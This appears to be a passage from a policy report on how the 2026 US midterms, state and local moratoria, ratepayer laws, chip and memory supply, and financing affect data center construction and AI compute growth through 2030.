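Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins on the same day. The law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent campaign issue and says in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates from both parties campaigned on utility bills that voters linked to data centers, as well as on job losses and children's use of chatbots.

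Data centers were most prominent in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won, made them central to his campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* recounts that a similar message had worked a year earlier, when Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the race for governor of Virginia after promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity.

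Analysts disagree about how much the issue affected the national result. In the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's view seems more plausible. Democrats also won in Kansas and South Carolina, so Brown could well have won in Ohio without mentioning data centers.

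The election may still affect construction, because the winners will write the next laws. Hashim expects Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict data centers further. Democrats also took control of both chambers in Arizona and of the Texas House, according to Bonatesta. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology companies' share prices fell after the election on fears of a slower buildout. But they think Democrats agree on little about AI, so a Democratic majority does not guarantee a moratorium.

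In WilmerHale's *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026), an October account of a seminar, Jonathan Davidson predicts that after the election, officials in some places will replace broad pauses with rules that set conditions for building. Elected officials have a reason to do this, since a permanent ban would give up the tax revenue.

### Moratoria and bans

The New York terms in the table below come from ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The Texas information comes from Weber's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026), and Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States* and Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on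 Data Centers* describe the Maine bill, and S&P Global (2026) describes the bill in Congress.

| Government | What it covers | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New sites above 50 MW | Up to a year from July 2026 | In force |
| Texas, grid connections | New data centers | Until the state completes an audit | Audit due by December 2026 |
| Texas, environmental permits | Data center permits | September to November 2026 | Ended |
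| Maine | New sites of 20 MW or more | Until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April 2026 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | New applications | Not given | Adopted in September 2026 |
| US Congress | All new sites and upgrades | Until Congress passes AI legislation | Introduced in March 2026 |

More than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions by August, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. That is well under 1% of the almost 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. The percentage understates the effect, because most of those places have no large power line nearby and no developer would consider them. Data centers are concentrated in places such as Loudoun County, which has more of them than most countries.

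At least 15 state legislatures have considered a data center moratorium. The bills' size thresholds vary widely, from 50 MW in South Dakota to 5 MW in South Carolina and 1 MW in Virginia, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. A Wisconsin bill would stop even existing data centers from operating. Most of these bills have little chance of becoming law, but a developer choosing between states has to consider that a later version might pass while its site is under construction.

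Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers. The moratorium would last until Congress, among other things, required the government to review AI products before release. S&P Global suspects that the bill is mostly theatrics. It will expire with the current Congress in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump supports data centers, so he would almost certainly veto it.

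### How much capacity the pauses cover

New York's pause would affect much less capacity than the total seeking grid connections in the state. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) puts that total at more than 12 GW of large projects. It includes factories and other large users, so the pause would affect at most about 2.4 GW if a fifth of the total led to a connection, which is the IEA's estimate for American data center requests.

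Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) suggests an even lower figure. At $10 billion per gigawatt, a typical announced price without chips, $10 billion of development is about 1 GW. If the $10 billion includes chips, the capacity is closer to 0.2 GW. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20 MW threshold, but few AI data centers large enough to affect national totals would be between 20 and 50 MW.

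The Texas pause covers far more capacity but has probably delayed it less. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centers could face delays, while many others fall outside the governor's order. The roughly 205 GW of projects eligible for Batch Zero were not due to receive their power allocations until spring 2027. If the audit ends in December as planned, it will delay them by a few months.

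Texas regulators kept working on some data center permits after Abbott ordered a moratorium. Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). Regulators resumed reviewing environmental permits two weeks after the election. The timing suggests that the campaign influenced the pause, although Abbott had demanded information about water and power that regulators needed.

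The broadest estimate is from Goldman Sachs, which told investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data center capacity, Hashim reports. Applied to the 48 GW that the IEA expects the country to add by 2030, that would be about 22 GW. The bank's estimate includes pauses that no government has adopted.

Even if all those pauses happened, the loss by 2030 would be much smaller than 22 GW. If 45% of the roughly 10 GW due each year were delayed by one year and no developer moved elsewhere, about 4.5 GW would open in 2031 instead of by the end of 2030, or about 4% of the capacity the IEA expects the world to add. Pauses that governments kept renewing would have a much larger effect, as Dublin's restrictions on grid connections have had since 2021.

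Moratoria can also move data centers elsewhere. A company that has only an option on land in New York loses very little by looking in Pennsylvania instead. A company that has already finished its grid studies would do better to wait out a one-year pause, because a new study in the grid that covers Pennsylvania takes about two years. Short moratoria therefore tend to delay advanced projects and relocate early ones, and neither effect reduces the national total for long.

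### Laws that speed up construction

The federal government has mostly tried to help developers. In July 2025, President Trump directed agencies by executive order to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 MW and to make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Counties usually have less control over building on federal land, so these sites avoid some local opposition.

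Faster federal permits help less on private land, because the refusals usually come from a county board or town council. States have more power to overrule those bodies. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centers certified by the state. This is the most direct way to remove a local veto, but West Virginia has had few data centers, so it is a poor test of whether the law would work in Virginia or Ohio. Residents who lose local control over zoning can still challenge air permits or vote against the legislators who passed the law.

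Britain has created AI Growth Zones, where the government helps developers with planning permission and grid connections. In the United States, the proposed POWER Up Act would give federal regulators more authority over connecting large data centers to the interstate transmission grid. The act could shorten grid delays in states with slow procedures, but it wouldn't require any town to approve a data center.

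States also compete for data centers with tax breaks. The North Dakota Legislature describes newer proposals that attach conditions on energy, the environment and jobs to these incentives. The conditions make the tax breaks easier to defend to voters but less valuable to developers.

### Laws that make data centers pay

Many of the new state laws and rules try to stop data centers from raising other people's electricity bills, mainly by putting very large customers in a separate group with its own rates and contracts. Oregon did this in 2025 for data centers above 20 MW, which must sign contracts of at least ten years. Ohio regulators ruled the same year that new data centers above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

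A 2025 Texas law requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have filed similar requests elsewhere in the state. The grid operator can also order newly connected sites to cut their power use in an emergency. New York's governor has included contributions to grid upgrades in the package that came with the moratorium.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills with the same aim, according to WilmerHale. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The bipartisan GRID Act would protect households from higher bills, and the Power for the People Act would create separate connection procedures and rates for data centers. States set most retail electricity rates, so their laws will probably matter sooner than any of these bills.

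Developers can accept such rules because grid upgrades can be a small part of a project's cost. Suppose a 500 MW site needs $200 million of new lines and substations. If the utility spread that cost over a million households, each would pay $200. If the developer paid instead, it would add 1% to the cost of a $20 billion site, and few companies would cancel a project for that.

The rules discourage developers who were never likely to build. After the Ohio decision, AEP Ohio's list of data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Most of the 17 GW that disappeared was probably speculative or duplicated elsewhere, rather than lost construction. A shorter list helps the remaining developers because the utility can plan for projects that are likely to go ahead.

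Making data centers pay could also reduce opposition, but probably not by much. Half of Americans think data centers are bad for home energy costs, yet only about one in five opponents in Gallup's poll gave costs of any kind as a reason. More opponents object to the water and energy that data centers use, and a county would still have to answer them even if it could prove that residents' bills would not rise.

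## Estimates of how far delays slow AI compute growth

A moratorium or a late substation reduces how many gigawatts of data centers open in a given year. AI companies care more about compute, the total calculating capacity of their chips. Compute can grow quickly even when power grows slowly, because each new generation of chips does more calculations with the same electricity.

### From power to compute

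The growth in compute is the product of two other growth rates:

growth in compute = growth in available power × growth in compute per watt

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the power available for AI grows by 25% a year, compute grows by 75% a year (1.25 × 1.40 = 1.75). If power grows by only 15% a year, compute grows by 61%. Over five years, compute would grow about 16-fold in the first case and 11-fold in the second.

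The slower path ends with a third less compute, but it reaches the 16-fold mark only about ten months after the faster path because its compute is still growing by 61% a year. Better chips account for most of the growth on both paths, multiplying compute by 5.4 over the five years. On the slower path, power grows by 15% a year, which only doubles compute over the same period.

Measurements at the largest AI sites roughly confirm the 40% annual growth in compute per watt. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year. Compute per watt therefore rose by about 43% a year. Only a handful of sites have held either record, so the close match is partly luck.

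The 40% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and describes the best chips available. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of a broader set of chips improved by only 26% a year. At that rate, the two power paths would give about 10-fold and 6-fold growth in compute. The average chip in use also lags behind the newest because companies run their chips for several years. Companies can add compute without a new grid connection by replacing old chips at an existing site.

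The same relation gives an estimate of compute growth under the IEA's outlook. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold and then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling. Adding the roughly 90 GW of AI capacity that the WEO expects by 2030 gives 120 GW, or growth of 32% a year. If compute per watt also improves by 40% a year, the world would have more than 20 times as much AI compute in 2030 as in 2025, even with the bottlenecks that the WEO already allows for.

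### Why the four limits do not add up

Suppose a 500 MW site needs two and a half years for its buildings, three for its transformers and five for its substation, and all three jobs start together. The site opens after five years, when the substation is finished. Halving the wait for transformers would not change that date. Cutting the substation work by three years, to two, would open the site only two years sooner, because the transformers would still take three years.

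A lawsuit that stopped construction of the buildings at the same site for a year would not delay its opening, because the buildings would still be ready before the substation. A lawsuit that stopped work on the substation for a year would delay the opening by the full year.

Overlaps between the limits matter just as much across the whole industry. If each of the four limits delays 20% of projects, the total share delayed is 20% if they all affect the same projects, 80% if no project faces more than one, and 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) if they occur independently. Nobody knows which case is closest to reality, because queue records, order books and lists of contested projects come from different organizations and rarely identify the same sites.

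Canceled projects also free up chips, transformers and grid capacity that other developers can use. If manufacturers could supply chips for 25 GW of data centers in a year and developers had sites ready for 28 GW, opponents could block 3 GW of sites without reducing compute. Blocking another 2 GW would leave 2 GW of chips with no site to install them in.

### Late projects and canceled projects

Suppose developers plan to add the WEO's 120 GW at 24 GW a year for five years, and 30% of each year's additions, or 7.2 GW, runs into problems.

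| What happens to the 30% | Added after five years | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opens one year late | 113 GW | 7 GW |
| Opens two years late | 106 GW | 14 GW |
| Canceled, with half rebuilt elsewhere two years later | 95 GW | 25 GW |
| Canceled | 84 GW | 36 GW |

If the delay is one year, each year's late projects open the following year, so only the final year's late projects are missing at the end of the period. After the first year, developers add 24 GW a year, as they would have without the delay. Delays keep reducing growth only if they keep getting longer. Canceled capacity, by contrast, accumulates from year to year.

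If all the missing capacity were for AI, canceling 36 GW would leave 84 GW of AI capacity instead of 120 GW, and 30% less compute. In this example, AI power grows by about 18% in the final year and compute by about 65%, so the cancellation would set AI compute back eight or nine months. The one-year delay would set it back about six weeks.

Even that estimate may overstate the effect of a delay, because a developer that hasn't yet bought its chips can fill a late site with newer ones, which would provide about 40% more compute from the same power. But if the developer has already bought its chips, billions of dollars of hardware lose value in storage.

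The 30% is only an illustration, but the difference between the rows is real. A count of "blocked or delayed" projects could fit any row of the table. Telling which row applies requires a record of what developers do after a refusal, and that record is missing.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

The best-known estimate of power as a limit on AI comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. Training runs are the long computations that produce new AI models. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and the report examines whether that could continue to the end of the decade.

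In "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030 if training compute kept growing at its recent rate. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other overhead. A 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient, lower-precision calculations to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

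They then estimated how much power one company could obtain. American data centers had about 40 GW of capacity, which 15% annual growth would raise to about 90 GW by 2030. Non-AI uses would take 60 GW of that. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated a range of 2 to 45 GW.

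They made similar estimates for chips, training data and the unavoidable delays as signals pass through the chips during a training run. The table gives the results as multiples of the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model from 2023.

| Limit | Largest possible training run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over several US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip manufacturing | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
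| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays inside the run | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The researchers concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. The trend required 6 GW of power, only slightly less than their central estimate of 8 GW for supply. Their ranges for power and chips overlap almost completely, so it was uncertain which would become the limit first.

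The study's power estimate now looks too low. It put American AI data centers at about 3 GW at the end of 2023 and 30 GW in 2030. By the end of 2025, 30 GW of AI chips had been sold worldwide. If half of them were in the United States, as Epoch AI's later work assumes, the country had already reached about 15 GW.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute updated the forecast in a white paper, *Scaling Intelligence*. They expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year. Better chips and longer runs provide part of that growth, and the rest requires more power. For example, if compute grows 4.5 times, efficiency 1.4 times and the length of runs 1.15 times, power has to grow 2.8 times. They estimated that power would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would bring the largest training runs to between 4 and 16 GW by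 2030.

Longer training runs had previously saved a lot of power, but many runs now last more than 100 days. The researchers expected this saving to shrink because companies don't want to wait much longer for a model when rivals are improving theirs so quickly.

They also thought AI data centers could plausibly need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, including more than 50 GW in the United States, but warned that the upper end of their range might not be feasible. They did not model the supply of power in detail, so the white paper is better evidence of AI companies' demand for power than of how much will be available to them.

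Another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimated how long a company waits for compute at different levels of investment. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying them takes about half a year. Building an ordinary data center takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and an advanced chip factory four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

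Investors would want to see what one expansion earned before paying for the next, so the waits would add up. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until around 2035.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for results. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days. The researchers acknowledged that the effect could be about half as large.

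Later spending figures show no slowdown at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The prediction could still come true later in the decade, when further growth will depend on building more factories and power plants.

By July 2026, Epoch AI was more optimistic about power. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, and that the country can probably supply enough electricity. His main reason is that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips will pay whatever the power costs.

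The cost argument is persuasive about what companies will pay, but outbidding another company for a turbine doesn't increase the world's supply of turbines. The increase from 30 GW in the 2024 study to 100 GW in 2026 also reflects a change of method. The 2024 figure started from how fast utilities and data centers were expanding, while the 2026 figure extends the trend in demand.

Other forecasters are more worried. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* quotes Linglan Wang, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability". Yet Gartner still expects rapid growth, with the power needs of the world's data centers rising from 132 GW to 290 GW by 2030. That increase of 158 GW is larger than the IEA's 120 GW.

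In July 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW by 2028. The IEA expects the country to add roughly 10 GW a year. Even if all of that went to AI, the total would rise from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to only 45 GW by the end of 2028. Anthropic has an interest in faster permits and grid connections, but its estimate is not extreme compared with the other estimates.

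### What AI companies are short of

AI companies clearly lack compute, but it is harder to tell which input is in short supply. Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up with demand in April 2026, and paying customers faced usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of this shortage may have come from cautious ordering, because companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic has since expanded a great deal, spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

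Chip makers are also struggling to meet demand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips continued to "outstrip supply".

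A year earlier, in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the BG2 podcast that the company was short of powered buildings, not chips, and could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. Both accounts can be true, because one company may have bought chips early and be waiting for a substation while another has a finished hall and is waiting for chips.

Demand could outgrow supply even if every data center opened on time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the world's newest Nvidia chips could together produce. It models the chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusts the results to match real tests. At the end of 2025, the chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending mostly on how much text the model had to read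 for each request.

Estimated demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. The demand estimate is less certain than the capacity estimate because the researchers had to infer it from Google's traffic and from how heavily programmers at a few companies use AI. If a shortage comes, they expect the best models to become more expensive and ordinary users to switch to smaller ones.

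### Chip supply as a rival limit

Chip sales have been growing much faster than the IEA's outlook implies. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Because chips' energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power that new chips need has grown more slowly, at about 1.8-fold a year.

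Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, that trend would mean about 24 GW of new chips in 2026 and 42 GW in 2027. By this rough extrapolation, manufacturers would sell enough chips to fill the WEO's 90 GW of new AI capacity by about mid-2028, two years earlier than the WEO projects. Growth would have to slow sharply for the WEO to be right.

Memory supply will probably slow AI compute growth first. It can support about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, which would cover the 2026 figure but fall far short of the 2027 figure. If new memory factories open on schedule, chip makers could supply more than 25 GW a year from 2028, and sites with power would become the more likely limit.

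AI compute growth showed no clear sign of slowing by autumn 2026. Some data suggest that growth in new capacity has eased further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% in the third quarter, and their total computing capacity doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

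Governments could also change which limit comes first. Epoch AI studied a hypothetical US national AI project and concluded that, for a while, power would limit it less than chips would. A government that treated AI as an emergency could move a project to the front of every queue, which private developers can't do. Other customers would then wait longer.

### Finance and the fall in AI shares

Some people in the industry think money is the tightest limit. The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips. It cited Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030. Together these imply about $7 trillion of investment, well above the $4 trillion in the WEO. Chip rental companies borrow heavily to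 buy chips, so a shortage of capital affects them sooner than it would Google or Microsoft.

Even the largest technology companies now need outside funding. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The IEA warned in April that the pace of data center growth would depend on market sentiment and what investors expected AI to earn.

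Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, investors had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A separate company buys the chips with the borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

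The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of computing capacity, and Google guarantees part of the rent. The data centers cost about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, which is close to the prices developers usually announce.

These loans show that investors will finance AI companies with short track records if a stronger company shares the risk, but they also concentrate that risk. Broadcom, the investment firm Apollo and others want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of projects through 2028. A default by one large AI company could make lenders doubt all of them at once.

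Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Reuters (2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. Local opposition can therefore reduce the money available for data centers even in places that welcome them.

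A moderate rise in interest rates wouldn't stop the leading companies from adding compute. An extra 3 percentage points on Anthropic's $50 billion of debt would cost $1.5 billion a year, less than 4% of what it now spends on compute. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to make new loans.

Projects that already have financing are fairly safe. Lenders have committed, for example, to pay for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Most sites planned for 2029 and 2030 still need financing, so if share prices stay low, the effect on capacity would appear two or three years later. Part of that effect would be the cancellation of projects that would otherwise have used scarce transformers and turbines. Epoch AI's conclusion remains reasonable for 2027, but the fall in share prices has weakened it for the end of the decade.

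### More useful work from the same power

Measuring chips only by how many calculations they perform understates some of their progress. AI agents move large amounts of data between memory and processors, so faster memory can help them more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A company with a fixed power supply can therefore run many more agents by installing new chips, even if the chips' calculations per watt improve less.

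AI models are also becoming more efficient, and the IEA says the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Power still matters because companies use much of the saving for agents and other energy-intensive applications. But a power shortage would hold back the newest and most demanding uses of AI more than the familiar ones.

The leading AI companies can also increase their compute by taking a larger share of what already exists. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that others probably hold most AI compute. For example, a company that raised its share of the world's compute from 10% to 20% while the total doubled would quadruple its own compute. This can work for a few years at most. After that, a leading company's compute can grow only about as fast as the world total, so delays to new data centers would affect it much more directly.

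### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 5 GW of power in one place may be able to get 500 MW in each of ten places. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to the model over fiber-optic cables to keep the copies the same. These exchanges take time, so the cables have to carry enormous amounts of data quickly.

Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, averaging a little over 800 MW each. Its researchers still expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because a single site is simpler to run.

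Answering users' requests is even easier to spread across buildings, since each request can go to a different one. Anthropic's five newly financed data centers each have between 168 and 430 MW of computing capacity. The company could expand at all five sites at once because it used several developers that already had grid connections and permits.

Spreading data center capacity across several sites avoids a limit at one substation or in one county. It doesn't increase the total electricity supply, and each site needs its own permits and transformers. Ten medium-sized projects may also face opposition from ten sets of neighbors, although a single refusal would then block only a tenth of the company's planned capacity.

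### Building abroad

AI companies can also build in countries with more spare power or faster permits. This moves capacity out of the United States, so a delay that matters a great deal to American policymakers may hardly reduce global compute.

The Gulf states are attractive sites for data centers because they have gas, land and money to invest, but the conflict there has made them riskier. The IEA reports that data centers have been targets in conflict zones. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

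China is adding power and data centers quickly but has less access to the best chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Part of the gap may be due to the size of the sites. But Huawei uses its own Ascend chips, and chips that do half as many calculations per watt need twice as much power for the same compute.
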